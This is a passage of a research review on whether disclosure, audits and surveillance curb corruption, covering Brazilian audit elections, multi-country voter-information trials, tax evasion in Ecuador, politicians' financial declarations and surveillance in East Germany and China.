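Raffler and colleagues compare their results with those of similar health trials. These include two from the Transparency for Development project, in which villagers in Indonesia and Tanzania planned how to improve care for mothers and newborns.

| Trial | Year it began | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | More citizen pressure? | More use of clinics? |
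|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 2015 | 28 | No | No |
| Tanzania | 2015 | 59 | No | No |
| Uganda, larger trial | 2014 | 59 | No | No |
| Uttar Pradesh, India | 2016 | 78 | Not reported | Yes |
| Uganda, first trial | 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | 2012 | 145 | No | Yes |

The programmes seem to do more where children's health is worst. A village meeting that persuades more parents to take sick children to the clinic can save lives when few already go, but there is less to gain when most do. Child mortality in Uganda halved between the two trials, which may explain why similar meetings had such different results. In the later trial, child deaths did fall in areas where they had been most common at the start.

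Six trials are too few to establish this pattern, since the countries and programmes differed in other ways. But the table gives little support to the original idea that people who learn about bad service will discipline those responsible. That happened only in the first Ugandan trial. In Sierra Leone, clinic use rose and child deaths fell without any increase in citizen pressure.

Results from schools and other services are also mixed. One of the more promising programmes mailed Indonesian households cards about the subsidised food they were entitled to. This fits Olken's finding about wages, because a household that knows it should receive 15 kilograms of rice has a personal reason to complain when it gets 10. Disclosure to citizens is more likely to reduce theft when it tells particular people what officials owe them.

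### Publishing what governments pay

Governments spend much of their money on procurement, the purchase of goods and services. An official can steal by overpaying a friend's company or by paying a company that does not exist.

Making prices visible may reduce overpayment. The Buenos Aires government began circulating the prices that public hospitals paid for identical supplies, and prices then fell by 15%, according to research by Di Tella and Schargrodsky that Avis and colleagues describe. Hospital directors and their superiors could now see, for example, that one hospital paid 10 pesos for something another bought for 8. However, this happened during a crackdown on corruption, so prices may have fallen partly because officials feared punishment.

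A Brazilian experiment shows that the threat of an audit can reduce waste and corruption even without new public data. In May 2009 the audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would randomly choose 30 of them for an audit a year later, which raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. Zamboni and Litschig found that the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

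AI could make inflated prices in published procurement records easier to spot, because software can compare millions of purchases that no auditor has time to read. But it would have missed most of the theft from Java's roads, where the records gave accurate prices but overstated quantities. Someone would still have had to dig into the road to find that rock was missing.

Somebody also has to act on what the software finds. Companies that lose a bid may be more likely than the general public to act on procurement data, because they know what the work should cost and, like Java's unpaid labourers, have a personal reason to complain, since they could win the contract if a court cancels the original award. Their complaints will achieve little, though, if the court answers to the official who rigged the bid.

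## Do voters punish the corruption they are shown?

Voters can remove a mayor they suspect of stealing gravel, though a villager acting alone can do little. Avis and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the effect of Brazil's audits to mayors' fear of losing an election, and that fear makes sense only if voters react to what auditors find.

Exposing a corrupt mayor changes a person's vote only if five conditions are met. The voter has to receive the information, believe it, and find it worse than what she already assumed. She also has to care about it more than she cares about her party or the job the mayor found for her brother, and she needs another candidate who seems better. If half of the voters who meet the earlier conditions also meet the next one, about 3 in 100 will change their vote (0.5⁵).

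### Brazil's 2004 elections

Brazil's audit lottery let researchers study this chain in a real election. Towns voted in October 2004, while the programme was under way, so chance determined which mayors' audit reports came out before the vote. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared 205 municipalities audited before the election with 168 audited after it, all with first-term mayors who could stand again. It counted the violations in each report that pointed to corruption, such as rigged tenders, fake receipts and inflated bills. Mayors in the two groups were about equally corrupt, but only voters in the first group could have learned of the audit findings before the election.

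Mayors audited before the election were on average 3.6 percentage points less likely to be re-elected than those audited afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. But the effect depended on what the auditors found. Among mayors audited before the vote, about 53% of those with no violations were re-elected, compared with about 20% of those with three. Among mayors audited afterwards, close to 40% were re-elected, almost regardless of what the auditors later found. Voters seem to have assumed that their mayor was somewhat corrupt, then rewarded mayors who were cleaner than that and punished those who were worse.

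After adjusting for differences between towns and mayors, Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate of the effect of publication, in percentage points, was:

change in chance of re-election = 6.8 − 7.0 × number of violations

A mayor whose report listed three violations therefore lost about 14 points. The estimate leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations. Including them lowers the 7.0 to 3.8, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. However, a version that includes every municipality and lets the effect level off still gives a loss of about 18 points at three violations. Voters probably did punish corruption, but the exact size of the penalty is uncertain.

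Local radio seems to have greatly increased the audits' effect on elections. About 27% of the municipalities had a local AM station. In those with one station, a report with three violations cut a mayor's chance of re-election by 16 percentage points, compared with about 4 points in those with none. Clean reports raised the chance by 17 points where there was a station. The lottery did not decide which towns had radio, so voters in towns with and without it may have differed in other ways, but the result held when Ferraz and Finan allowed the effect of audits to vary with education, income, inequality and population density.

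Rival candidates also spread the news. According to a newspaper that Ferraz and Finan quote, the mayor of Viçosa, a small town, lost by 200 votes to a challenger who had publicised the audit with pamphlets and a large television screen in the town centre.

### Lost votes that challengers did not gain

In an experiment in Mexico, Chong and colleagues gave voters corruption findings from independent audits. The governing party lost votes, but turnout also fell and challengers did not gain, as Grossman, Humphreys and Mueller (2019) report in *Information and electoral accountability*.

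In a town of 100 adults, for example, 30 might plan to vote for the mayor's party, 24 for its main rival, and the rest not at all. If a damaging audit report then leads four of the mayor's supporters and two of the rival's to stay home, the mayor's party loses more than a tenth of its votes but still wins by 26 to 22.

Grossman and colleagues suggest that the information left Mexicans disillusioned with politics in general. If so, it would have failed to move votes to other candidates, because someone who concludes that all politicians steal has no reason to switch to another one. Landlords in Kampala reacted similarly. After they saw the names of people who had not paid their property tax, they became less likely to pay it themselves.

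### Six trials with one plan

Studies of voter information had given mixed results by the mid-2010s, and they were hard to combine because each team had tested something different. Researchers were also more likely to publish a trial that found an effect. The network Evidence in Governance and Politics tried to solve both problems with a project named Metaketa. Seven teams planned randomised trials in six countries, agreed on how to measure the results, and registered a joint analysis before they had any data. They promised to publish whatever they found. The Indian trial collapsed, which left six trials in five countries.

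*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of experiments by several research teams. In the two months before an election, each team gave randomly chosen voters factual information that compared the incumbent with other politicians. Voters received it privately, by flyer, text message or video.

Most teams had first asked people what they believed. In Benin, they asked whether the local deputy took part in parliamentary sessions more or less than other deputies. Voters who had overestimated their deputy, such as those who answered "a little more" when the truth was "much less", were put in the bad-news group, and those who had underestimated their deputy were put in the good-news group. The researchers then compared people in each group who got the information with people in the same group who didn't. Voters had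 plenty to learn, because their beliefs barely correlated with politicians' actual performance (0.05, where 0 means no relationship).

Bad news changed the incumbent's share of support by +0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +3.5), and good news changed it by +0.6 points (−2.0 to +3.2). No individual trial found a significant effect on votes either. According to Grossman and colleagues, policy experts who had seen the details of the campaigns had generally expected strong effects.

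The researchers also checked whether other reasonable analyses of the data would have changed the answer. Bad news had a significant effect on votes in 0.6% of the 18,886 versions they ran.

Results from one of the Ugandan teams show why it helped to agree on the analysis in advance. Four of its members reported separately that text messages about budget irregularities had changed how people voted for district councillors. In *Meta-Analysis*, Dunning, Bicalho and colleagues (2019) note that this result depended on choices the team had not registered, such as leaving out constituencies where the incumbent had changed party. The messages had no detectable effect on votes for the chairs of the same districts.

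The trials are good evidence that such campaigns rarely reduce support for incumbents by more than about 3 points. They cannot rule out a smaller loss, which could decide a close race. Only half of the trials gave voters information about the misuse of public money, so the evidence on corruption is more limited than the size of the project suggests.

These results cast some doubt on whether exposure usually lowers turnout, as it did in Mexico. Bad news was associated with turnout about 2 percentage points higher, although this difference could be due to chance.

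### Where the chain broke

After the elections, most teams tested whether voters remembered what they had been told.

| Trial | What voters learned about the incumbent | Increase in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benin | How active the deputy was in parliament | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Brazil | Whether auditors had rejected the town's accounts | 3.8 points (could be chance) |
| Burkina Faso | How good local public services were | No comparable test |
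| Mexico | How much public money the town had misspent | 14.9 points |
| Uganda, videos | Policy positions and experience | 11.9 points |
| Uganda, text messages | Irregularities in the district budget | 0.0 points |

Overall, people who got the information were only 7.2 percentage points more likely to answer correctly. In Mexico, 32% of people who were sent the flyer remembered receiving it, as did 6% of the comparison group, who were not sent one.

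Too few people absorbed the information for it to have moved many votes. About 40% of voters in the bad-news group would have supported the incumbent without it. If only the extra 7.2 in every 100 voters had learned anything, and every incumbent supporter among them had defected, the incumbent would have lost about 3 percentage points (7.2 × 0.4). The trials could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more. They therefore show that leaflets and text messages are a poor way to inform voters, but provide much less evidence about what well-informed voters would do.

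Dunning and colleagues place more of the blame on the next steps. On average, people who got the information did not change their view of how honest or hard-working the incumbent was. Neither their trust in the kind of source it came from nor how far it differed from what they had believed made a detectable difference. But if few people took the information in, average opinions could not have changed much, so this result does not show that voters who understood it ignored it.

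Party loyalty, another common explanation, made no detectable difference to how people responded to the information, although people attached to the incumbent's party were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to vote for the incumbent. Voters who shared the incumbent's ethnicity, and those who expected the incumbent to offer gifts for votes, also responded no differently from other people. The response was no larger in close races. These comparisons split the sample into smaller groups, so they could have missed modest differences.

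A second experiment by the Brazilian team suggests that a personal stake matters. The researchers told voters how local pupils' scores on a national literacy test had changed under the mayor. Parents of schoolchildren punished mayors for poor results. Similarly, Indonesian villagers had recovered their own missing wages but not the village's missing gravel.

In the joint analysis, however, voters did not respond more strongly to information on the subject they had said they most wanted to hear about. A parent's interest in the local school may be much stronger than a preference stated in a survey.

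### Why people say they would punish corruption

*Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti, 2020) combined the results of many experiments and found that corruption reduced candidates' vote share by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments. The effect was approximately zero in field experiments, where real voters learned about real politicians.

In a typical survey experiment, people read about an invented candidate, and a randomly chosen half also read that the candidate took bribes. Everyone then says whether they would vote for the candidate. Respondents give up nothing by rejecting a corrupt candidate, and admitting to an interviewer that they would support one is embarrassing. In a real election, voting against a corrupt mayor might mean giving up someone who shares their views on abortion or who paved their street, and nobody sees their ballot.

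Survey respondents also all read the accusation, have little reason to doubt it, and have no long-standing loyalty to an invented candidate. If people voted as they say they would, but the information reached only 7.2% of voters, as in the Metaketa trials, the candidate would lose about 2.3 points (32 × 0.072), too little for those trials to detect reliably. Part of the difference between survey and election results may therefore come from who gets the information, rather than from people exaggerating their principles.

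Incerti thinks field and survey experiments can both mislead. Field experiments often use weak messages that many people never receive. Some surveys try to be more realistic by asking people to choose between candidates who differ in several ways, such as party, experience and honesty. Incerti recommends using these surveys to compare realistic candidates as a whole. The average penalty for corruption is less informative, because it mixes cases where voters have an attractive alternative with cases where they do not.

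### Why Brazilian voters reacted in 2004

The results from Brazil's audits and the Metaketa trials differ less than they appear to. Ferraz and Finan mostly measured whether mayors stayed in office, which a small swing can decide. Among mayors who ran again, each additional violation reduced the margin of victory by 3.4 points. A voter who switches from the mayor to the main rival changes the margin by two votes, so fewer than 2 switchers in every 100 voters would produce this effect. The Metaketa trials could easily have missed a change of that size.

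The way the information spread probably explains much of the remaining difference. The Metaketa team in Brazil gave individuals audit findings very similar to those from 2004, and votes did not change. A radio station, by contrast, can repeat a story for weeks and explain what an inflated invoice means. Many Brazilian stations also have phone-in programmes where listeners complain about corruption.

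Broadcasting also creates common knowledge, meaning that people know a fact and know that others know it too. This matters because a voter angry with the mayor may see little point in backing a challenger unless she expects her neighbours to do the same. Three of the Metaketa teams tested this by giving some voters the information in public. Good news delivered publicly raised support for incumbents by 5.5 points, mostly because of a very large effect in Benin. But bad news delivered publicly had no detectable effect, so these trials offer no evidence that common knowledge helps voters punish incumbents.

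Timing is a less convincing explanation. Many of the Brazilian reports came out months before the election, which gave challengers time to use them, while the Metaketa teams waited until the last weeks to inform voters. But Ferraz and Finan found no sign that reports released just before the vote had a different effect from earlier ones. In an experiment in India described by Grossman and colleagues, slum residents received newspapers with report cards on politicians shortly before an election, and better-performing incumbents gained votes.

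The audits may also have hurt mayors in ways largely unrelated to informing voters. Auditors sent their findings to prosecutors, and a mayor under investigation may lose donors and allies. Ferraz and Finan measured the combined effect of being audited and having the results published, although they found no evidence that exposed mayors were less likely to run again.

Other research also suggests that mass media can help voters punish corruption. Press coverage of corruption seems to have caused Italian members of parliament to lose their seats, and a Mexican experiment found that information on Facebook may be effective when it reaches a large share of voters. But in Brazilian towns where mayors controlled radio stations through licensing, the stations helped them win more votes.

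An AI assistant that answers a voter's questions about her mayor would inform her privately, much as the flyers did. She would be more likely to take in the answer because she asked for it, but she would not know whether her neighbours had heard the same thing. AI may influence elections more through journalists and rival candidates, who can use it to search thousands of pages of audit reports and have good reasons to broadcast what they find.

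### Politicians react even when voters do not

Several politicians behaved as if the Metaketa campaigns threatened them. In Benin and Mexico, the share of people who had heard the incumbent or the incumbent's party talk about the subject was 7 percentage points higher in areas where voters received bad news than in other areas, where it was 11%. In some Mexican towns, political operatives distributed fake flyers that imitated the researchers' design but contained partisan attacks. The Indian team planned to tell voters about politicians' criminal records, and the largest parties had agreed. The team stopped after representatives of a small party that had not agreed put fieldworkers in danger.

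This may have removed the place where information mattered most. Dunning and colleagues calculate that the overall result for good news would have been significant only if the Indian trial had found an effect of at least 17 points on votes, far larger than in any other trial. They also conclude that information campaigns may be easiest to run where they will achieve least.

Politicians can also counter damaging information without blocking it. In the Philippines, politicians whose performance had disappointed voters bought more votes. Campaigners who measure only the election result could conclude that voters did not care, when the incumbent had paid to keep their support.

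Politicians may overestimate how much voters will react. That mistake could benefit the public, because a mayor who wrongly expects to lose the next election if exposed still has a reason to steal less. In Puerto Rico, mayors reduced corruption when auditors came the year before an election, but not when they came the year after.

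## How do people adapt when they know they will be seen?

People who expect exposure sometimes behave better, as Puerto Rico's mayors did before elections, but they can also respond in ways reformers did not intend. Village officials in Java seem to have given more road jobs to relatives once they knew auditors would check their accounts, and employers seem to bargain harder once staff can see each other's pay. Such responses can cancel much of the benefit of disclosure, and a study that measures only the newly visible behaviour will miss them.

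### Moving the lie to another line

A company pays tax on its revenue minus its costs, so it can cheat by understating revenue or overstating costs. Ecuador's tax office could estimate many firms' revenue by adding up what their customers reported buying from them, along with card sales and exports, but it hardly used this information before 2011. In 2011 and 2012 it emailed almost 8,000 firms whose declared revenue was too low and asked them to correct their old tax returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied how the firms responded.

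Most firms did nothing. Between 11% and 19% filed a new return, depending on the round of emails. Some emails never arrived, but firms also had little to fear from ignoring the request. The tax office could prosecute them only if it had delivered a written notice by hand, which it could not afford to do on this scale.

The firms that did declare more revenue seem to have admitted only what they thought the tax office knew. They declared 93 cents for every dollar of the gap when the email stated the tax office's figure, but only 36 cents when it gave no figure. Either way, they also raised their claimed costs, on average by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue they declared.

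Ecuadorian firms had to give 15% of their profit to their employees and pay 25% tax on the rest. If a firm declared $100 of revenue that it had previously left out, and its costs stayed the same, it would owe its employees an extra $15 and pay $21.25 more in tax on the remaining $85. If it also claimed another $96 in costs, its profit would rise by only $4, so it would owe its employees an extra 60 cents and pay 85 cents more in tax.

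Ecuador would have collected another $193 million if every firm in the two later rounds had declared its missing revenue and changed nothing else, but all three rounds together brought in about $2 million.

Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably fake. Firms most often raised their "Other Administrative Costs", which are difficult to check. An honest firm that had forgotten some of its sales would also have forgotten the costs of making them, but over half of the revenue gaps were larger than $50,000, and 28% of the firms had originally declared no revenue at all, which is hard to do by accident. Some of the added costs may still be real, because firms sometimes understate both revenue and costs to look too small to be worth auditing.

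In Denmark, by contrast, people hid almost none of the income that employers and banks reported. One likely reason is that Danish employees have few business costs to invent. Third-party reports prevent most evasion when they cover nearly everything that determines the tax, but Ecuador's covered only some of a firm's costs. AI could match many more invoices, but someone would still have to check whether the firm really paid the costs that no supplier had reported.

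### Avoiding choices that leave a long record

Officials may also avoid a useful procedure because it gives auditors more to criticise. Public bodies in Chile can buy things through an auction, which any qualified firm can enter, or through a direct contract with a supplier they choose. In *Distortion by Audit*, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2023) found that audits led these bodies to use fewer auctions. The government had been encouraging auctions because they are more open and competitive, and the audit agency's leaders had assumed that audits would, if anything, increase their use.

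The audit agency gave each public body a secret score based on its size and complexity, and was more likely to audit those above certain cutoffs. Bodies just above a cutoff were 16–19 percentage points more likely to be audited than those just below it. The share of their spending that went through auctions was 7–9 points lower, and the share that went through direct contracts was 6–8 points higher. Crossing a cutoff led to an audit in only about one case in six, so the effect of an actual audit must be several times larger, but the data are too imprecise to estimate how large.

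To find out why, the researchers persuaded the agency to record every check it made in a later set of audits covering 105 contracts. Auditors made about 51 checks on each auction and 19 on each direct contract. They found about 4.5 violations per auction and 1.8 per direct contract, or roughly 9 per 100 checks in both cases. Buyers were therefore no more careless when they ran auctions, but they were cited for more violations, and auctions were twice as likely to lead to a formal investigation.

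Of the 213 procurement officers who answered a survey, fewer than a fifth thought that dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties were very likely after such violations. But two-thirds expected a reprimand, and 73% thought the overall consequences would be at least as bad as losing 5% of their income for a year. An honest official who wants to avoid a reprimand therefore has a good reason not to use auctions.

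Direct contracts are sometimes the better choice, such as when a hospital urgently needs a spare part. But more than half of the increase in direct contracts came from those that officials justified as emergencies, an excuse that auditors find hard to disprove later. Firms that had not sold to a public body before also became less likely to win its contracts. Prices rose by about 10–15% among the products that had shifted most towards direct contracts, although the researchers could compare prices only for a small and unusual group of purchases.

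The shift away from auctions was about half as large in the second year. Audited buyers may have gone back to auctions, or buyers in the comparison group may have learned to avoid auctions too, since many of those buyers were audited the following year. In the second case, the harm would have spread even though the measured effect shrank.

Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking only a sample of the steps in each auction and checking more closely whether direct contracts were justified. AI could make the problem worse if auditors used it to check every document and then judged officials by the number of errors, because the officials who kept the fullest records would look the worst.

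### Performing for the audience

People can sometimes satisfy an audience without changing what they do, for example by promising to manage tax responsibly, which readers cannot check. Under a 2016 reform, large companies in Britain must publish their tax strategy. Bilicka and colleagues found that companies wrote more about tax, mostly in stock phrases, but did not detectably change their tax planning (cited in Folkestad 2025, *Tax disclosure requirements*). Even companies with the most to lose from a bad reputation responded this way.

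Publishing figures may have more effect than describing principles. The EU announced in 2021 that large multinationals would have to disclose key financial data, country by country, starting in 2026. Before the public had seen any of the figures, effective tax rates rose by 5–8 percentage points among firms that faced more media scrutiny and had ratings for their social and environmental conduct. Rates at banks, which are exempt, fell by more than 7 points, according to TaxProf Blog's *Soffe & Incerti* (2026). Banks differ from other multinationals in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the rule caused the difference. But a company that expects readers to see how little tax it pays has a reason to pay more, which it wouldn't have if it only had to describe its principles.

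An audience can also make people prepare better and disagree less. Until 1993, most members of the committee that sets US interest rates believed that nobody kept a lasting word-for-word record of their meetings. They then learned that transcripts existed, and the central bank began publishing them with a five-year delay. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to compare what members discussed before and after the change, focusing on newer members, who had more of a reputation still to build.

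When the committee discussed the state of the economy, newer members covered more topics and cited more data, which suggests they had prepared more. When it discussed what to do about interest rates, they interrupted less and kept closer to the chairman's topics. Hansen and colleagues think the extra preparation mattered more overall, because newer members had more influence on what others discussed next. This does not show whether the committee made better decisions about interest rates.

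Speaking up in public can be riskier in a one-party state. In an experiment for *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), Malesky, Schuler and Tran arranged for an online newspaper to profile randomly chosen delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly and report how they questioned ministers. On average, this did not change the delegates' behaviour. But in provinces with more internet users, where more people could read the profiles, profiled delegates took less part in the questioning and were later less likely to be re-elected.

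Vietnamese voters have little power to reward an outspoken delegate, because the ruling party controls who can run for office. A delegate who embarrasses a minister in front of a large audience may therefore lose the party's support without gaining anything from the public. The finding about internet use is less certain than the overall result, because provinces with more internet users also differ in other ways. Still, the finding shows why a policy that makes politicians work harder in a democracy might make them quieter elsewhere.

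Some audiences like the behaviour that disclosure is supposed to discourage. From 2007, after a scandal over company payments to politicians, Germany required federal MPs to publish their outside jobs and income. In *Outside Income as a Signal*, Neisser and Wehrhofer (2026) used tax returns to compare federal MPs' outside incomes with those of state MPs, who did not have to publish anything. The two groups' incomes had moved in parallel before 2007, but afterwards federal MPs' outside incomes rose by 24% relative to state MPs'.

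The increase seems to have come from right-leaning MPs. The tax data did not include party membership, so the researchers estimated it from deductions for party fees, which are higher in left-leaning parties. They also asked 4,000 German voters to rate fictional MPs. Right-leaning voters thought MPs with more outside income were more competent and hard-working, while left-leaning voters thought these MPs represented their voters less well. A conservative MP who also worked as a lawyer may therefore have gained from showing that she still had clients.

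Another possibility is that MPs had always earned this money but began to declare more of it to the tax office. Neisser and Wehrhofer think this is unlikely, because outside income did not rise in 2005 and 2006, when MPs already had to report it privately to parliament and knew it might become public. This argument isn't conclusive, because an evader could have waited for the court ruling that settled whether it would. But the number of outside activities that right-leaning MPs disclosed also rose relative to other MPs, which suggests they were doing more outside work.

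Politicians may also win votes just by being open. In a survey across several countries, people preferred politicians who were open about their outside income, even when it was large, according to the science news service idw.

### Do the dishonest leave, or the private?

People who don't want their finances made public can also leave office or decide not to run. By 2018, 161 of 175 countries had financial disclosure laws (Szakonyi 2018). Some German MPs challenged their country's law in court, arguing that it invaded their privacy and would discourage entrepreneurs and others from running. If such laws mainly drive out people who value their privacy, voters may lose good candidates without getting more honest ones.

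India offers a way to tell these groups apart. Since November 2003, candidates for state and national office have had to declare what they, their spouses and their dependent relatives own. State elections follow fixed cycles of about five years, so 11 states voted in the 18 months before the rule began and 11 in the 18 months after. *Financial disclosure and political selection* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2019) compares how often politicians ran again in the two sets of states.

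The rule made no difference in the first election after it took effect. In the second, the share of sitting members who stood again fell by 13 percentage points. The timing matters because voters can see how much richer a member has become in office only after a second declaration. If a member declares 2 million rupees in 2003 and 20 million in 2008, voters will want to know where the other 18 million came from. In a survey experiment in the state of Bihar, voters associated such increases with corruption but did not mind if a politician had been rich to begin with.

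The disclosure rule did not change how often runners-up stood again, whether they had lost narrowly or heavily. If members were leaving simply to keep their finances private, runners-up should have dropped out too, since they would have had to declare the same information to run again. Members with that motive should also have left before their first declaration. Those who did stand again became more likely to win, which suggests that voters preferred them to the members who had left.

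This is fairly good evidence that a general dislike of disclosure did not drive the departures. It does not prove that everyone who left was corrupt, since a member whose land had legally risen tenfold in value might also have left to avoid accusations. The study also follows only people who had already run for office, so it misses anyone, such as a doctor or business owner, who never ran because of the rule.

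Russia began requiring candidates for local office to declare their income and assets in 2015. Szakonyi (2022), in *Indecent Disclosures*, studied 25,642 elections held at different times around the change. About 25% fewer sitting politicians stood again, and there were 10% fewer candidates with suspicious financial histories. Potential candidates with something illegal to hide were especially likely not to run where the media were freer and law enforcement was stronger.

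The Russian results suggest that disclosure deters some dishonest people, particularly where someone might investigate them. But the two percentages describe different groups, so they don't show how many of the politicians who left were dishonest. An honest shop owner might also worry that a rival or a local official would misuse the disclosed figures.

One way to avoid losing such people is to have politicians declare their finances only to a government office, which would keep the declarations secret unless an investigation needed them. Djankov and colleagues (2010), in *Disclosure by Politicians*, describe this option but note that the media and voters can act only on what is public. Countries with public disclosure tend to have less corruption, but cleaner governments may be more willing to publish. Germany's private reporting had no detectable effect on MPs' outside income, although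 it lasted only about two years.

### Does wider visibility leave fewer places to hide?

Disclosure should be more effective when politicians find it harder to leave wealth out of their declarations. India unintentionally tested this in November 2016, when the government cancelled all 500- and 1,000-rupee notes. People had 50 days to exchange them or pay them into a bank. About 90% of the old notes ended up in bank accounts, which left records of cash that politicians might otherwise have kept hidden. Fisman and colleagues found that sitting state legislators were less likely to stand for re-election in states that voted after the cancellation than in states that voted before it.

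This suggests that some politicians had been using cash to keep their declarations modest, and that not all of them found an equally good substitute before the next election. Other effects of the policy could have contributed, since it also caused cash shortages that may have hurt the economy and made sitting members less popular. People may also need several years to find new hiding places. Fisman (2018) warned that politicians might get better at concealing their wealth as they got used to the rules.

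Politicians can also hide wealth inside the declaration itself. Neisser and Wehrhofer report that Kim and Neshat found that South Korean politicians manipulated the official valuations of their land to keep them low compared with market prices. This cut the politicians' tax bills, and they went on to do better in elections. Voters could see the land in the declaration but were misled about its value, so disclosure may have helped these politicians look less wealthy than they were.

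A false declaration is riskier when someone can compare it with other records. In 2018 the Anti-Corruption Foundation, led by the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, combined several data sources to show that the legislator Leonid Slutsky drove two Bentleys and a Mercedes on an official income of about $30,000 a year. Szakonyi used similar methods to look for other legislators with undeclared wealth, as De Kleer explains in *Corrupt politicians work less but support regime more*. In *Corruption and Co-Optation in Autocracy*, Szakonyi (2025) found substantial hidden wealth among roughly a quarter of members of Russia's lower house.

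So disclosure had not stopped these legislators from hiding wealth, but it had put a figure on record that others could check. With AI, such checks take much less work, because software can compare thousands of declarations with property registers, company records and photographs of cars. Whether this reduces concealment depends on whether the remaining ways of hiding wealth or income are harder to use. In Ecuador, a firm that could no longer hide revenue could invent costs instead by changing one line of a form, whereas an Indian politician with a large store of cancelled banknotes would have found it much harder to keep that wealth hidden.

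To find out whether people have stopped hiding things or only moved them, researchers need to measure the total as well as the part that has become visible. In Ecuador, the emails sent to firms would have looked like a success if researchers had measured only declared revenue. A better test would be to fully audit a random sample of the firms that received emails and a random sample of similar firms that did not, then compare the share of true profit each group had declared.

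Discovering hidden wealth may benefit the government rather than the public. Szakonyi describes the Russian legislators with hidden wealth as vulnerable, because the regime can threaten them with what it knows. They were less active in parliament and more often absent, and de Kleer's summary adds that they supported the regime more. A government that can find hidden wealth with AI may prefer not to reveal it, since a legislator has little reason to obey once everyone knows.

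## What differs when AI watches continuously and infers hidden facts?

A tax list shows one official figure for each person, once a year. AI makes it much cheaper to watch people all day and to infer facts that nobody recorded. Governments and employers tried both long before modern AI. The evidence about constant watching comes from East Germany's secret police, Chinese cities and monitored workplaces. Some of the clearest evidence about wrong inferences comes from governments that searched for welfare fraud.

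### East Germany's informers

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, watched East Germans mainly through unofficial informers. In the 1980s it had about 142,000 of them, or 0.84% of the population. They kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. People knew that the network existed, but not who belonged to it. Anyone they reported could lose a promotion or a university place, and relatives often got into trouble too.

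Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied whether the damage from Stasi surveillance lasted after East Germany ceased to exist in 1990. The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state, so simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places could mislead. They therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. These counties had the same laws, which the central government set, and similar economies, but sometimes very different numbers of informers, because each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory.

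The researchers compared such pairs of counties. Because local unrest might have affected a county's own number of informers, they used only the differences in informer numbers that they could predict from the other counties in each district. They took outcomes from a survey that began in East Germany in June 1990, and classified people by where they had lived in 1989, even if they later moved.

The average county had about 38 active informers per 10,000 people, with a standard deviation of about 14. An average county of 50,000 people would therefore have about 190 informers, and one a standard deviation above average would have about 70 more. The table shows the estimated effect of that increase.

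| Outcome after reunification | Effect of one standard deviation more informers |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | −0.10 standard deviations |
| Interest in politics | −0.26 standard deviations |
| Intention to vote | −4.5 percentage points |
| Monthly income of people in work | −€84 |
| Share of time unemployed | +1.4 percentage points |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | −1.6 percentage points |

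The survey asked about trust in 2003 and 2008, more than a decade after the Stasi was dissolved. Interest in politics was already lower in the early 1990s, but clear income losses appeared only in the mid-1990s. This order fits the researchers' explanation that people who trust less do worse in a market economy, where they have to deal with strangers. Some of the effects seem to have weakened in the 2000s.

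The result for trust depends heavily on the border comparison, so a reader who doubts that method has little reason to believe the result. Across all counties, people in more heavily watched places trusted strangers slightly more. The relationship became clearly negative only when Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties and adjusted for other differences. They suggest that the Stasi may have sent more informers to places where people were more trusting and the economy had more potential. That is possible, and the paired counties were similar in population, industry and past opposition to the regime.

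The study also cannot separate the effect of being watched from the effects of betrayal and punishment. Less education explains much of the income loss. Lichter and colleagues link the lower level of education to lower trust, but the Stasi could also keep suspects out of university. AI surveillance does not require anyone to inform on a friend, so it might do less harm to friendships. But the Stasi needed one informer for roughly every 120 people, and had to find, recruit and meet each one. A government with enough cameras and software could watch everyone with far fewer helpers.

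### Facial recognition and protest in China

Chinese police forces have been buying facial-recognition AI since the 2010s, and they buy more after local unrest. Cities with the most AI therefore tend to have a history of protest, so simply comparing cities could make the technology appear to cause unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, used weather data to avoid this problem.

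Weather affects whether people protest, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. The researchers used an algorithm to work out which local conditions, such as thunder or poor visibility, predicted unrest. They then checked whether weather that favoured protest led to less of it where the police already owned more facial-recognition AI. Their main estimate was roughly:

change in unrest = (0.92 − 0.23 × police AI) × protest-friendly weather

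Unrest, protest-friendly weather and police AI are all measured in standard deviations from their averages. Where the police owned an average amount of AI, one standard deviation of protest-friendly weather raised unrest by 0.92. Where they owned one standard deviation more, it raised unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a reduction anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

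The effect was at least twice as large where the police had bought high-resolution cameras as well as AI. Cameras alone did not detectably reduce unrest, probably because a picture of a crowd is of limited use to the police unless someone can identify the people in it.

The police did not buy AI at random, so cities with more of it could also have differed in other ways, such as being better governed and so having fewer angry residents. But AI bought by other local agencies did not measurably weaken the effect of the weather on unrest, which counts against this explanation. The data on unrest also come from news reports, which could have been censored. But Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, public demands and threats, which censors would probably not all treat alike.

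The study does not show why fewer people protested. The police may have tracked down organisers, or people may have stayed at home because they expected the cameras to recognise them. In the second case, the police would not need to arrest many people, and outsiders might wrongly conclude that people were content.

Police forces that had bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of those hires worked at desks. The need for officers on the street has always limited how closely a government can watch people, and AI seems to have begun to relax that limit.

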